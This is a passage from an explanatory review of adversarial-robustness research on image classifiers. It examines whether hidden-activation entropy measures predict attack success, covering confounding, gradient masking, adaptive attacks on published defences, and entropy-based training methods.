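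Correlating the changes between checkpoints removes this effect. A steady trend adds the same amount to every change, so it cannot contribute to the correlation, which in this example should be close to zero.

Unsteady trends can still produce a misleading correlation after taking differences. If two quantities both change quickly early in training and slowly later, their changes correlate too. A scheduled cut in the learning rate, which scales the weight updates, can make both jump at the same checkpoint. Taking differences also amplifies random error, which can hide a real relation that develops slowly.

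A better remedy is to train the network many times from different random starting weights, average each quantity over the runs at every epoch, and subtract that average from each run's value. This removes any trend that all the runs share, whether straight or curved. Researchers can then check whether the runs with unusually low entropy at epoch 50, for example, also have unusually low attack success then.

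### How pooling can reverse a correlation

Combining different architectures can hide a relation or turn it around. Suppose researchers train architectures A and B at three training budgets each:

| Training budget | Entropy, A | Attack success, A | Entropy, B | Attack success, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.0 | 60% | 1.2 | 90% |
| Medium | 1.8 | 50% | 1.0 | 80% |
| Large | 1.6 | 40% | 0.8 | 70% |

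Within each architecture, entropy and attack success fall together in a perfectly straight line, so the correlation is +1. Over all six networks, the average entropy is 1.4 and the average attack success is 65%. Multiplying each network's two deviations from these averages and adding the products gives −28. The squared deviations add up to 1.12 for entropy and 1,750 for attack success, so the pooled correlation is

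r = −28 / √(1.12 × 1,750) = −0.63

The sign changes because A has higher entropy than B at every budget and is also harder to attack. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Subtracting each architecture's averages before pooling restores the correlation of +1.

A perfect correlation within each architecture is not enough to predict attack success in one from data on the other. In A, attack success falls by 10 points for every 0.2 drop in entropy. Extending that line to an entropy of 1.0 predicts an attack success of 10%, but the network in B with that entropy has 80%. In this example, entropy could rank new networks within either architecture, but estimating their attack success would require calibrating each architecture separately.

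### A study of 1,344 networks

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, found this problem in 1,344 real networks trained on CIFAR-10. They varied eight settings: the architecture, the training method, the number of attack steps, the optimiser, the batch size, data augmentation, extra training data and early stopping. The training methods were ordinary training, PGD adversarial training, TRADES and another variant, MART. All the attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

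The study used 17 measures on each network, describing the size of the weights, the margins between class scores, the smoothness of the outputs, the flatness of the loss and the size of its gradients. It provides evidence about how robustness measures behave across many networks, but none of its measures used hidden activations, so it does not test any of the entropies or feature counts.

The main outcome was the robust generalisation gap, which also differs from attack success. The gap is robust accuracy on the training images minus robust accuracy on the test images, both under 10-step PGD, and it ranged from 0 to 70 points. A network that fails on every attacked image in both sets has a gap of zero, so a small gap is not a sign of robustness.

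Kim and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of network pairs that the measure and the outcome rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. In the example with A and B, six of the 15 pairs agree and nine disagree, so τ is −0.2.

In earlier work on ordinary generalisation, Jiang and colleagues changed one setting at a time and averaged the resulting values of τ. Kim and colleagues did this too, but also held one setting fixed while varying all the others. In the example, fixing the architecture gives a τ of +1, and changing only the architecture at each training budget gives −1. Reporting both lets readers see which setting is responsible for a weak overall correlation.

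No measure worked well everywhere, and τ varied widely between groups of networks. Part of that variation is unavoidable because, when only the number of attack steps changes, each group contains just two networks, so τ must be either 1 or −1. In those groups, τ for the size of the input gradient averaged −0.62, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.78, the value reported in the paper.

Several popular measures were almost uncorrelated with the gap over the whole population. The number of parameters had a τ of −0.03. Three measures of flatness, which describes how little the loss or error rises when the weights change slightly, had values between −0.07 and 0.05.

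Boundary thickness, roughly the width of the zone in which a network moves from one confident answer to another, had a τ of −0.02. The study that introduced the measure found that it worked, but compared only networks trained with PGD adversarial training. Kim and colleagues also found a strong relation among PGD-trained networks, but not across all four training methods.

A measure's correlation with the gap also depends on the mix of robust and non-robust networks. One flatness measure, computed on attacked images, had a τ of 0.59 with the gap across all the networks. This dropped to 0.26 among networks with a loss of at most 1.5 on attacked training images, a cutoff that excludes the non-robust ones. Much of the original correlation came from the difference between networks with some robustness and those with almost none. The correlation for boundary thickness became stronger under the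 same cutoff, going from −0.02 to −0.50.

### The same measures with a different outcome

The results changed again when Kim and colleagues replaced the gap with robust accuracy on the test images, which is closer to attack success:

| Measure | τ with the gap | τ with test robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Path norm, a measure of weight size | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Size of the input gradient | −0.42 | −0.17 |
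| Boundary thickness | −0.02 | 0.32 |
| Inverse squared margin | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| Loss on clean training images | −0.23 | 0.14 |
| Loss on attacked training images | −0.78 | −0.58 |

The loss on attacked training images was one of the best predictors of the gap. This relation is partly circular, because a low loss on those images usually means high robust accuracy on them, which is one of the two numbers used to calculate the gap. Regressions that explained 86% to 91% of the variation in the gap explained only 4% to 48% of the variation in test robust accuracy.

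The choice of outcome also helps explain an apparent conflict over flatness. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) reports a clear relation between flatness and low loss under PGD. Kim and colleagues tested a similar measure, which averages over random changes to the weights, and found that sharper networks had lower test robust accuracy (τ = −0.42). But sharper networks had smaller gaps (τ = −0.36), so someone who looked only at the gap would conclude that flatness was harmful.

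Kim and colleagues also checked more than 100 published models from RobustBench. Input-gradient size and several margin measures, including the loss, remained correlated with the gap on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Path norm did not remain correlated. Its τ on the CIFAR-10 models was 0.02, compared with 0.35 among the networks they trained themselves.

### Training budget, clean accuracy, width and scale

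A confounder is a third factor that affects both the measure and attack success. Training budget is the most obvious one, because training against larger perturbations usually makes networks harder to attack and may change their activations for unrelated reasons. The partial correlation estimates what remains after removing the straight-line effect of a confounder z:

r(x, y given z) = (r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

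Suppose training budget has a correlation of 0.9 with a measure and −0.9 with attack success. If the measure and attack success have a correlation of −0.81, their partial correlation controlling for training budget is zero, because its numerator is −0.81 − (0.9)(−0.9) = 0. The measure then adds nothing to a prediction of attack success based on training budget.

A simpler control is to compare networks trained at the same budget, as Kim and colleagues did. This is a narrower test, because if larger budgets make networks robust partly by lowering their entropy, it leaves out that part of the effect. But someone who already knows how each network was trained gains little from a measure that cannot distinguish networks trained at the same budget.

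Attack success depends partly on clean accuracy, so a measure that tracks clean accuracy can appear to track robustness. Researchers can compare networks with similar clean accuracy and report robust accuracy alongside attack success. They can also recalculate attack success using only the images that every network classifies correctly without an attack. Those images are likely to be easier than average, so this result should supplement the full results.

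Width and architecture can shift a measure's whole range. Kim and colleagues computed the logarithm of the product of the layers' weight norms, which ran from about 50 to 100 for ResNet-18 and from about 140 to 200 for a wide residual network. Its τ with the gap was 0.18 over all the networks but averaged 0.37 within architectures. A raw activation sum and an entropy with a maximum of log N have the same problem because both depend on the number of units. Comparing networks of equal width is the cleanest control. Dividing a measure by its largest possible value helps, but half the maximum may not mean the same thing in a narrow layer as in a wide one.

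Researchers can test for confounding by activation scale by rescaling a ReLU network in a way that preserves its outputs, then recomputing the measure. A sound measure should not change. As a related precaution, Kim and colleagues merged normalisation layers, which rescale activations, into the neighbouring convolutions before computing some of their weight measures. *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025) argues that measures of ordinary generalisation should also respect the network's invariances. It also recommends checking whether a measure changes a lot after small changes in training that barely affect performance.

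### Test budget and attack strength

Almost no attacks succeed at a very small test budget, and almost all succeed at a very large one. In both cases, attack success barely differs between networks, so no measure can predict much of the difference.

Between these extremes, the ranking of two networks by attack success can change with the attack budget. Suppose 30% of the images in network P lie within 2/255 of a decision boundary and the rest are at least 16/255 away, while every image in network Q lies between 6/255 and 10/255 from a boundary. A perfect attack with a budget of 4/255 succeeds on 30% of P's images and none of Q's. At 12/255, it succeeds on 30% of P's images and all of Q's. A measure computed from clean activations gives each network one value regardless of the test budget, so it can agree with only one of these rankings.

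Weak attacks can create a correlation that disappears under stronger ones. Scaling up a network's final scores can mask its gradients from PGD and also changes any measure that depends on the scale of the scores. Across networks with different scales, such a measure could correlate well with PGD success but fail to predict AutoAttack success. Two attacks with the same nominal ε can also differ in strength, as the 48-network MNIST study showed.

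Kim and colleagues compared 10-step PGD with AutoAttack on 30 RobustBench models. The robust generalisation gaps from the two attacks were almost linearly related, with two exceptions. This supports using PGD to estimate the gap, but it is weaker evidence that PGD measures attack success well, because errors that affect training and test images equally cancel when the gap is calculated. If PGD gives 70% robust accuracy on training images and 50% on test images, while AutoAttack gives 60% and 40%, both gaps are 20 points even though PGD overstates robustness by 10 points.

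### A correlation of 0.756 across 1,000 adversarial examples

In *Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations*, Echeberria-Barrio, Gil-Lerchundi and colleagues (2024) reported a correlation that appears to support an internal measure of robustness. They studied a classifier that sorts images of breast tissue into cancer and non-cancer. It consisted of VGG16, a pretrained convolutional network, followed by a fully connected network of 770 neurons.

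The researchers attacked this classifier, added the adversarial examples to its training data and retrained the fully connected part. Unlike the min-max procedure, this form of adversarial training does not produce new attacks as the weights change. For each of 1,000 adversarial examples, they counted how many non-zero connections from the hidden layer to the output layer differed between the original and retrained networks. The count correlated at 0.756 with how reliably the retrained network had learned the example. The paper does not specify the type of correlation or how the researchers measured reliability.

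Each data point is an adversarial example, and all of them come from one original network and its retrained version. The correlation therefore cannot show which of several networks is more robust. It also does not measure robustness to new attacks. The retrained network classified 90% of the old adversarial examples correctly, but the researchers could still generate new ones without much difficulty.

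The experiment's design also made some correlation likely. Retraining left VGG16 unchanged, so the fully connected part still received the same input for each example. Its answer could change only if retraining changed the hidden layer's output or how the output layer used it.

The same paper contains a more useful test of transfer, although the researchers did not present it as one. They tried two defences that use an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs data, to remove the attacker's noise. One cleaned the image, and the other cleaned VGG16's output. They counted the neurons in the fully connected part that took part in each prediction:

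| Autoencoder cleans | Old adversarial examples stopped | Participating neurons, input layer | Participating neurons, hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image | 70.5% | Fewer for almost all examples | More for almost all examples |
| VGG16's output | 60.4% | More for most examples | No clear trend |

Both defences stopped most of the old attacks, but they changed the neuron counts differently. A rule that robust networks use fewer neurons would have worked for only one layer under one defence.

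### Attention entropy and the activation function

A transformer divides an image into patches, and its attention weights determine how much each patch draws on the others. In the usual design, softmax makes these weights sum to one. The weights also serve as a rough explanation of a prediction, since they show which patches the network drew on. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) studied whether an attacker can change such explanations by slightly altering the image.

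Softmax attention weights can provably move further when the lowest entropy they can reach is smaller. With two patches, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 have an entropy of 0.69. If the entropy can fall no lower than 0.61, the weights can move only to about 0.7 and 0.3, a Euclidean distance of 0.28. With no lower limit, they can move to 1 and 0, a distance of 0.71. The entropy limit therefore restricts how far the weights can move, but it does not give how much the image must change to move them.

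Experiments on a vision transformer using a ten-class subset of ImageNet agreed with the prediction. Higher learning rates lowered attention entropy, and explanations from the more concentrated attention were easier to change. Mehrpanah and colleagues then replaced softmax with a function based on GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) that does not force the attention weights to sum to one. Higher learning rates still concentrated the attention, but the explanations became harder to change.

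The relation between entropy and stability therefore depended on how the network computed its attention weights. The researchers tested five replacements for softmax, including ReLU and softplus, and described the benefit as highly sensitive to this choice. Without softmax, the weights must also be converted to shares that sum to one before entropy can be computed, so entropy values with and without softmax may not be directly comparable.

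These results concern the robustness of explanations rather than predictions. The attack was designed to rotate the explanation as far as possible, with a small penalty for changing the network's output, so a successful attack could leave the predicted class unchanged. The results show that an entropy relation can change with the architecture, but they are not evidence about the sign of any relation between attention entropy and attack success.

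One comparison in the paper involves adversarial training. In the softmax transformer, average attention entropy rounded to 5.3 in every reported layer after both ordinary and adversarial training. The maximum possible value was 5.27, so attention was close to uniform in both networks. But adversarial training lowered the sensitivity of explanations based on input gradients from 0.11 to 0.08, a change that attention entropy didn't show at this precision.

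### Attack success in language models

Many different outputs from a language model could count as a successful attack, so measuring attack success requires a rule for judging them. Elimadi's GPT-2 Small study measured the rise in loss instead, so it has no attack success rate to compare with its feature counts.

To compare a hidden-layer measure with attack success, researchers would need to apply the same judging rule and the same limit on attack attempts to every model. They would also need to test each model on ordinary requests, because a model that refuses everything could have an attack success rate of zero.

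### A study that could settle the question

To test convincingly whether the correlation carries over, researchers would choose the formula, the layer, the clean images and the expected direction of the relation before measuring attack success. For example, they could train four architectures on three datasets, with four training budgets and five random starts for each combination, giving 240 networks. They would fit a prediction of attack success from the measure on some of these networks, then test it on an architecture, a dataset and a range of training budgets left out of the fit. Holding out each factor separately, before holding them out together, would show which change breaks the relation.

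The attacks would need to be strong at several test budgets. AutoAttack is a reasonable minimum, with adaptive attacks added for any network that might mask its gradients. Kim and colleagues estimated that running AutoAttack on their whole collection would take at least a year on six graphics processors, partly because measuring the gap requires attacking the training images too. A transfer study needs only test images, and with 1,000 of them, the standard error of an attack success rate near 50% is about 1.6 percentage points.

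The measure should also be compared with simpler predictors. One baseline would use only the training budget and clean accuracy, and another would use a short PGD attack. If ten steps of PGD predict AutoAttack success better than a sparse autoencoder does, and with less compute, there is little reason to use the autoencoder to estimate robustness, though it might still help explain why a network is robust.

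The results should include the error for every held-out group, because an average can hide a complete failure in one of them. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) applied this standard to ordinary generalisation, using 24 measures and 1.6 million comparisons of rankings. No measure did well in every environment, although some did well in 90% of the environments on the house-number dataset SVHN.

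If the measure ranks held-out networks correctly but misestimates how often attacks on them succeed, it can still help choose between networks of the same architecture. If it does not improve on the baselines for a new architecture or dataset, the original correlation does not carry over, even if it was strong.

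## Training on an activation measure instead of on attacks

A correlation between transition entropy E_T and robustness does not show that either causes the other. A stronger test is to train a network to have a higher E_T without using adversarial examples. This should lower attack success if high E_T makes a network robust, but not if E_T is only a side effect of robustness.

An activation measure could still be a good indicator of robustness even if training on it did not make a model more robust, because the measure may capture a side effect of robustness. An apparent improvement in robustness would need checking, because training changes many things at once and an attack can fail for other reasons.

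### Entropic retraining

Sperl and Böttinger ran this experiment. They had seen E_T, the average drop in raw activation entropy from one layer to the next, rise during adversarial training, so they designed a loss that raises it directly:

L = L_CE + λ · (Ê_T − σE_T)²

L_CE is the usual cross-entropy loss on clean images, E_T is the value in the original trained network, and Ê_T is the value in the network as it retrains. The squared term is smallest when Ê_T is σ times the original value, so a σ above 1 pushes a positive E_T upwards. (It would push a negative E_T further down.)

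They retrained three small convolutional networks with λ = 1. They set σ to 1.65 for LeNet-5 and a second MNIST network with more filters, and to 1.01 for a CIFAR-10 network. If E_T starts at 100, the penalty starts at 65², or 4,225, when σ is 1.65 and at 1 when σ is 1.01.

The researchers then ran five attacks. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes the same kind of steps as PGD but starts from the clean image instead of a random point nearby. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that flips the prediction. The budgets were 0.3 (ℓ∞) and 4.5 (ℓ2) on MNIST, and 0.03 and 0.95 on CIFAR-10. The table gives attack success rates before and after retraining, with clean accuracy in the last row.

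| Attack | LeNet-5 | Second MNIST network | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.92% → 14.48% | 99.76% → 1.07% | 100% → 83.15% |
| BIM, ℓ∞ | 99.95% → 3.48% | 99.65% → 0.06% | 100% → 80.05% |
| FGSM, ℓ∞ | 79.56% → 2.95% | 59.89% → 0.06% | 96.17% → 75.75% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.04% → 5.19% | 99.58% → 0.72% | 100% → 69.41% |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 | 4.16% → 0.58% | 4.75% → 0.01% | 98.39% → 67.03% |
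| Clean accuracy | 99.05% → 97.73% | 99.13% → 99.07% | 83.10% → 85.60% |

The Carlini–Wagner results on MNIST are not usable because the attack almost certainly malfunctioned. It succeeded on only about 4% of images against the undefended LeNet-5, while PGD with the same ℓ2 budget succeeded on 99%. The attack often returned a completely black image, and the researchers discarded those cases. With the black images included, its success rate was 90.84% before retraining and 90.58% after. A network gives every black image the same label, which is wrong for about nine in ten digits, so an attack that returned only black images would succeed about 90% of the time.

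### Missing comparisons

The paper describes the gain in robustness as comparable to that of adversarial training, but its result tables include no adversarially trained network. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Learning Shared Information* (Yu, Smedemark-Margulies and colleagues, 2022) provides a rough benchmark. Its MNIST network, trained on PGD examples with ε = 0.3, had 99.16% clean accuracy and 95.54% accuracy under 40-step PGD, an attack success rate of 3.7%. Entropic retraining did worse than this on LeNet-5 and better on the second network.

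On CIFAR-10, training on the activation measure gave much less robustness than PGD training. Its clean accuracy was 85.60% and the attack success rate was 83.15%, which leaves a robust accuracy of 14.4%. PGD training reached 44.3% in Pan and Yao's tests, which used a larger network and a stronger attack, AutoAttack.

Sperl and Böttinger also did not retrain a network for the same number of updates without the entropy term. LeNet-5 originally trained for 24 epochs in batches of 64, or about 22,500 weight updates. Entropic retraining ran for 200 epochs in batches of 4, or about 3 million updates. Training for that long on digits the network already classifies correctly can keep increasing its scores, which shrinks the cross-entropy gradient that PGD follows. A control with λ = 0 would show how much of the result comes from the extra training. A second control, with σ = 1, would keep the penalty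 but hold E_T at its original value.

The CIFAR-10 network nearly serves as that second control. Its target was only 1% above the original E_T, yet PGD success fell by almost 17 points. Such a small rise in E_T is unlikely to have caused that drop.

A ReLU network can also satisfy the penalty by rescaling its activations, without becoming harder to attack. For example, doubling activations of 0.01 and 0.02 raises the raw sum of −a ln a, where a is each activation, from 0.124 to 0.207. Gradient descent may not rescale them this way, but nothing in the loss discourages it.

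### Gradient masking and its warning signs

A low attack success rate can mean that a network has few adversarial examples within the budget, or that the attack cannot find them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined the second possibility, gradient masking. They identified three causes in the design of defences:

- Operations with no useful derivative, or numerical errors, make the gradient wrong or non-existent.
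- Randomness in the network makes the gradient different on every pass.
- Very deep or repeated computation makes the gradient vanish or explode.

Rounding a network's scores very finely masks the gradient without making the network more robust. The rounded scores form a staircase with a gradient of zero on every step, so PGD can't use the gradient to choose a direction. But the network makes the same decisions as before, and an attacker can still find a direction by changing the image slightly and checking whether the score goes up or down.

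Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than attacks with many steps.
- Black-box attacks, which do not use the network's gradients, succeed more often than white-box attacks, which have full access to the network.
- Attacks with an unlimited budget fail on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss.
- Raising the budget does not raise the success rate.

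"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018. Seven relied on gradient masking, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially. PGD adversarial training, one of the two that did not rely on masking, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255).

### Signs of masking after entropic retraining

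Sperl and Böttinger's figures show the random-sampling sign. To check that retraining had not made the networks fragile, they measured accuracy on images with random noise of the same maximum size as the attacks. On the second MNIST network, the ℓ∞ noise lowered accuracy from 99.07% to 98.16%, so it made the network misclassify at least 0.92% of the images it had classified correctly. FGSM and BIM, which follow the gradient, each did this to 0.06% of those images, about a fifteenth as many as one random draw.

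On LeNet-5, noise changed the predicted class of at least 2.9% of the correctly classified images and FGSM changed that of 2.95%, so using the gradient gave a one-step attack almost no advantage over noise.

The difference between PGD and BIM is also suspicious. They were equally successful before retraining, but afterwards PGD succeeded four times as often as BIM on LeNet-5 and eighteen times as often on the second network. PGD's random start may have moved it away from a region around the clean image where the gradient had vanished. A difference in the number of steps, which the paper does not give, could also have contributed.

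The CIFAR-10 network shows none of these signs of masking. Noise changed its predictions on about 2% of the images it had classified correctly, and FGSM changed them on 76%. Its gradients were still useful for attacks, and most of the attacks still succeeded. The largest apparent gains from entropic retraining are therefore on the two networks with signs of masking, and the gain on the CIFAR-10 network is small.

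### Adaptive attacks

Sperl and Böttinger left adaptive attacks designed to target the entropy properties of their networks to future work. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used adaptive attacks to substantially reduce the accuracy of all thirteen published defences they examined, even though the designers of nearly all of them had already tested an adaptive attack.

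They found the part of each defence that earlier attacks had failed to handle, wrote the simplest loss that deals with it, and chose an optimiser that suits that loss. Different defences needed different attacks, and they concluded that nobody can automate the process. A fixed set of attacks such as AutoAttack is a good minimum, but it cannot replace this work.

One of their attacks directly threatens any detector based on activations. The attacker picks an ordinary image from another class and alters the input until the network's internal values match those produced by the image. One of the thirteen defences flagged inputs whose class scores changed unusually under random noise, and its designers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks. Matching the scores of an ordinary image cut detection to 17% or less. When the attacker also averaged over the noise, detection fell to zero and every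 attack still fooled the classifier. An entropy computed from a hidden layer would have the same weakness if an attacker could match the whole layer, because the entropy would match too.

Entropic retraining needs a different kind of test because it changes only the weights. The finished network does not calculate E_T when it classifies an image, so the attacker has no detector to evade. The test instead needs an attack that works even when gradients are uninformative. Many random restarts, a loss that does not vanish when the network is confident, and an attack that only queries the outputs would cover the most likely problems. AutoAttack includes versions of the last two.

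### The k-winners-take-all defence

The clearest case of masking through hidden activations is k-winners-take-all. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) proposed it as a replacement for ReLU. This activation function keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the others to zero, where k is a fixed fraction γ of the layer's size.

This makes the network's output jump. Suppose a layer has values of 5, 2.01, 2.00 and 1, and k is 2. The layer passes on 5 and 2.01. If a tiny change to the image raises the third value to 2.02, the layer passes on the third value instead of the second. If a unit in the next layer gives the second value a weight of 1 and the third a weight of −1, that unit's input drops by 4.03 because of a change of 0.02.

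Xiao and colleagues wanted these jumps because they can't be predicted from the gradient that an attacker follows. They proved that in a wide enough layer with random weights, even a small change to the input is very likely to alter the set of winners, so the attacker soon encounters a jump. The network can still learn because jumps are much rarer when the weights change than when the input does. A smaller γ produces larger jumps but slows training, so for γ below 0.2 they started with a higher value and lowered it gradually.

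Tramèr and colleagues tested ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with γ = 0.1 and a budget of 8/255. Ordinary PGD behaved erratically even with 400 steps and seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. So at each step they averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image, which smooths out the jumps and reveals the overall slope. A hundred such steps take 2 million gradient calculations per image.

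| Network with k-winners-take-all | Robust accuracy claimed | After the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 13.1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |

The second row is more important. Adversarial training with an ordinary activation function gives a ResNet-18 a robust accuracy of about 44%, so k-winners-take-all removed nearly all the protection that adversarial training normally provides. Adversarial training depends on an attack that finds damaging examples. If the activation function blocks that attack, the network trains on examples that are too easy.

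Xiao and colleagues had also tried a black-box attack, using examples made on a separately trained copy of the network. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) calls this test weak because the attacker did not adapt to the defence. Separately trained networks can differ a great deal inside, and Tramèr and colleagues note that attacks transferred between them typically succeed less than half the time.

The defence also intervenes unusually directly on a layer's activations. With γ = 0.1, a layer of 10,000 units can have at most 1,000 non-zero values, which cuts the maximum entropy of their shares from 9.2 to 6.9. The network had sparse activations on every input, clean or attacked, but its robust accuracy was zero, so sparsity alone is not enough to make a network robust.

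### Output entropy and label smoothing

Output entropy is easier to control than the entropy of a hidden layer, because the class probabilities already sum to one. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, subtracted 2H from the cross-entropy loss, where H is the output entropy, so that training rewards less confident predictions. They compared this with label smoothing, which moves some of the label's probability from the correct class to the others. They used strong smoothing, with a target of 0.334 for the correct class and 0.074 for each of the other nine.

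The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Each of the last two columns gives the lower of two robust accuracies under 40-step PGD, one with the attack on the cross-entropy loss and the other with the attack on the difference between class scores. The adversarial training used a budget of 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 8/255 | Robust accuracy, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
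| Ordinary | 94.78% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Higher output entropy | 94.71% | 5.01% | 0.70% |
| Label smoothing | 95.15% | 6.26% | 0.93% |
| Adversarial | 86.47% | 43.03% | 10.26% |
| Adversarial, higher output entropy | 87.87% | 44.52% | 17.79% |
| Adversarial, label smoothing | 88.31% | 43.75% | 17.09% |
| TRADES | 84.01% | 45.78% | 14.47% |

Neither higher output entropy nor label smoothing can replace adversarial training. Against only 10 steps of PGD they look much better, with accuracies of 37.49% and 46.12%, close to the 48.87% for adversarial training. But black-box examples made on another network reduced the higher-entropy network's accuracy to 13.26%, so an attacker without access to its gradients did better than one with access. Random search then found adversarial examples for 6% of the images on which the higher-entropy network had seemed to resist attack, and for 15% with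 label smoothing. The same search found none for the two adversarially trained networks that Jin and colleagues checked, one with the entropy term and one without.

When combined with adversarial training, both methods slightly raised clean and robust accuracy at 8/255, and raised robust accuracy by about 7 points at 16/255. Jin and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on the combination with higher output entropy, replacing the true labels in the attacker's loss with smoothed ones. Robust accuracy under this attack was 45.05% at 8/255, no lower than the figure in the table. They did not use AutoAttack, so the 1.5-point gain at the standard budget of 8/255 is less certain than the larger gain at 16/255.

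Their measurements also show how a plausible predictor of robustness can fail when training changes it. To estimate how far an attacker has to move an image, they divided the gap between the top two class scores by the network's largest gain from input to scores. Raising output entropy without adversarial training increased the average ratio from 0.19 to 2.81, well above the adversarially trained network's 0.64. But under a PGD attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the higher-entropy network had 16.6% accuracy, compared with 59.1% for the adversarially trained one.

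The ratio failed because the gain at the clean image did not hold in the area around it. Under attack, the higher-entropy network's scores deviated from a straight-line prediction about eleven times as much as the adversarially trained network's. Adding the entropy term to adversarial training produced a similar ratio, 2.99, without most of that curvature, and accuracy rose to 61.4%.

Training in the opposite direction, towards more confident outputs, can also appear to work. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017) penalised high output entropy. They reasoned that attacks usually push the second-highest class score past the highest, so a larger gap between the two should help. Accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 rose under white-box attacks but did not improve significantly under black-box attacks.

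Raising output entropy and lowering it each made white-box attacks fail more often. If output entropy controlled robustness, at most one of these changes should help, at least for similar networks. Gradient masking explains both results more easily. Lowering entropy makes the network more confident, which shrinks the cross-entropy gradient, while raising entropy leaves a strongly curved loss that an attack with few steps follows poorly.

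### Penalties on hidden representations

The information bottleneck suggests a more selective target, which is to keep what a layer needs to identify the class and discard the rest. Yu and colleagues applied this idea to pairs of images. They treated a clean image and its attacked copy as two views of the same object, and trained a late hidden layer to keep what the views share. With z and z′ as the layer's representations of the clean image x and the attacked image x′, the loss is

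L = a · CE(x′) + (1 − a) · CE(x) + b · D(z, z′) − c · I(z; z′)

CE is the cross-entropy loss, D is a KL divergence averaged over both directions, and a, b and c are weights. Minimizing D makes the two representations more similar. Minimizing it alone could give every image the same representation, so the last term favors z and z′ that carry information about each other. The researchers estimated this term with a kernel-based measure of dependence, which worked better in their tests than two estimators of mutual information.

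These are their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031:

| Training | Clean accuracy | 40-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 82.59% | 47.58% | 42.11% |
| Adversarial with shared information | 81.87% | 54.30% | 57.40% |

In the second row, AutoAttack succeeded less often than PGD. This is a warning sign, because AutoAttack includes improved versions of PGD and should be the stronger attack, as it is in the first row. It probably did worse because the method adds a layer that draws each representation at random from a Gaussian distribution. A gradient from one draw can be wrong for the next, and an image that fools the network once may not do so again.

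Athalye and colleagues handle random networks by averaging the gradient over many draws. The attacks that Yu and colleagues list don't, so 54.30% is best treated as an upper limit. The true gain over adversarial training could be much smaller than the 12-point gap between the two rows' lowest figures.

Yu and colleagues cite earlier work in which bottleneck training improved robustness without adversarial examples. Their own method attacks every training batch, so their experiments test an addition to adversarial training rather than a replacement for it.

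There is little evidence that recent methods that penalize hidden-layer activations, without training on attacks, withstand strong attacks. Alqithami's penalty, which encourages compact classes, failed under AutoAttack, and Ren and colleagues tested a loss with a similar aim only against the weaker FGSM attack. Democratic Training held up better, but it protects against universal perturbations rather than attacks made for each image, and it still searches for altered images during training.

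### Computing time and clean accuracy

Entropic retraining saves computation by avoiding the inner attack, but its long schedule uses up much of the saving. The CIFAR-10 network trained for 500 extra epochs. An iteration with a 10-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, so 500 epochs equal about 56 epochs of adversarial training, not counting the computation for the entropy term. Jin and colleagues trained their adversarial networks for 120 epochs with a 7-step attack. By this rough comparison, entropic retraining takes around half as much computation as their training, or somewhat more, and reaches a robust accuracy of at most 14.4%. Sperl and Böttinger report no training times, and on MNIST their batches of four images would have made poor use of a graphics processor.

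A fairer comparison is with adversarial training that uses a one-step attack. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, the one-step method LIET took 37% as long as PGD training and reached a higher robust accuracy. One-step training can already provide most of the robustness in less time, though with some risk that training collapses.

Clean accuracy is the better argument for entropic retraining. Retraining raised the CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy by 2.5 points and left the second MNIST network's almost unchanged, whereas adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Jin and colleagues' ResNet-18 by more than 8 points. But a method can easily preserve clean accuracy if it leaves the network nearly as vulnerable as before. Label smoothing, for example, also preserved clean accuracy, and its robust accuracy was 6%.

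The entropy term and label smoothing are more useful as additions to adversarial training. They need only the class probabilities, which the network already computes, and in Jin and colleagues' tests they recovered 1.4 and 1.8 points of clean accuracy with no loss of robustness. The shared-information method needs more time and memory. Yu and colleagues measured an increase from 2.47 to 3.81 seconds per training iteration and from 2.20 to 3.48 gigabytes of memory.
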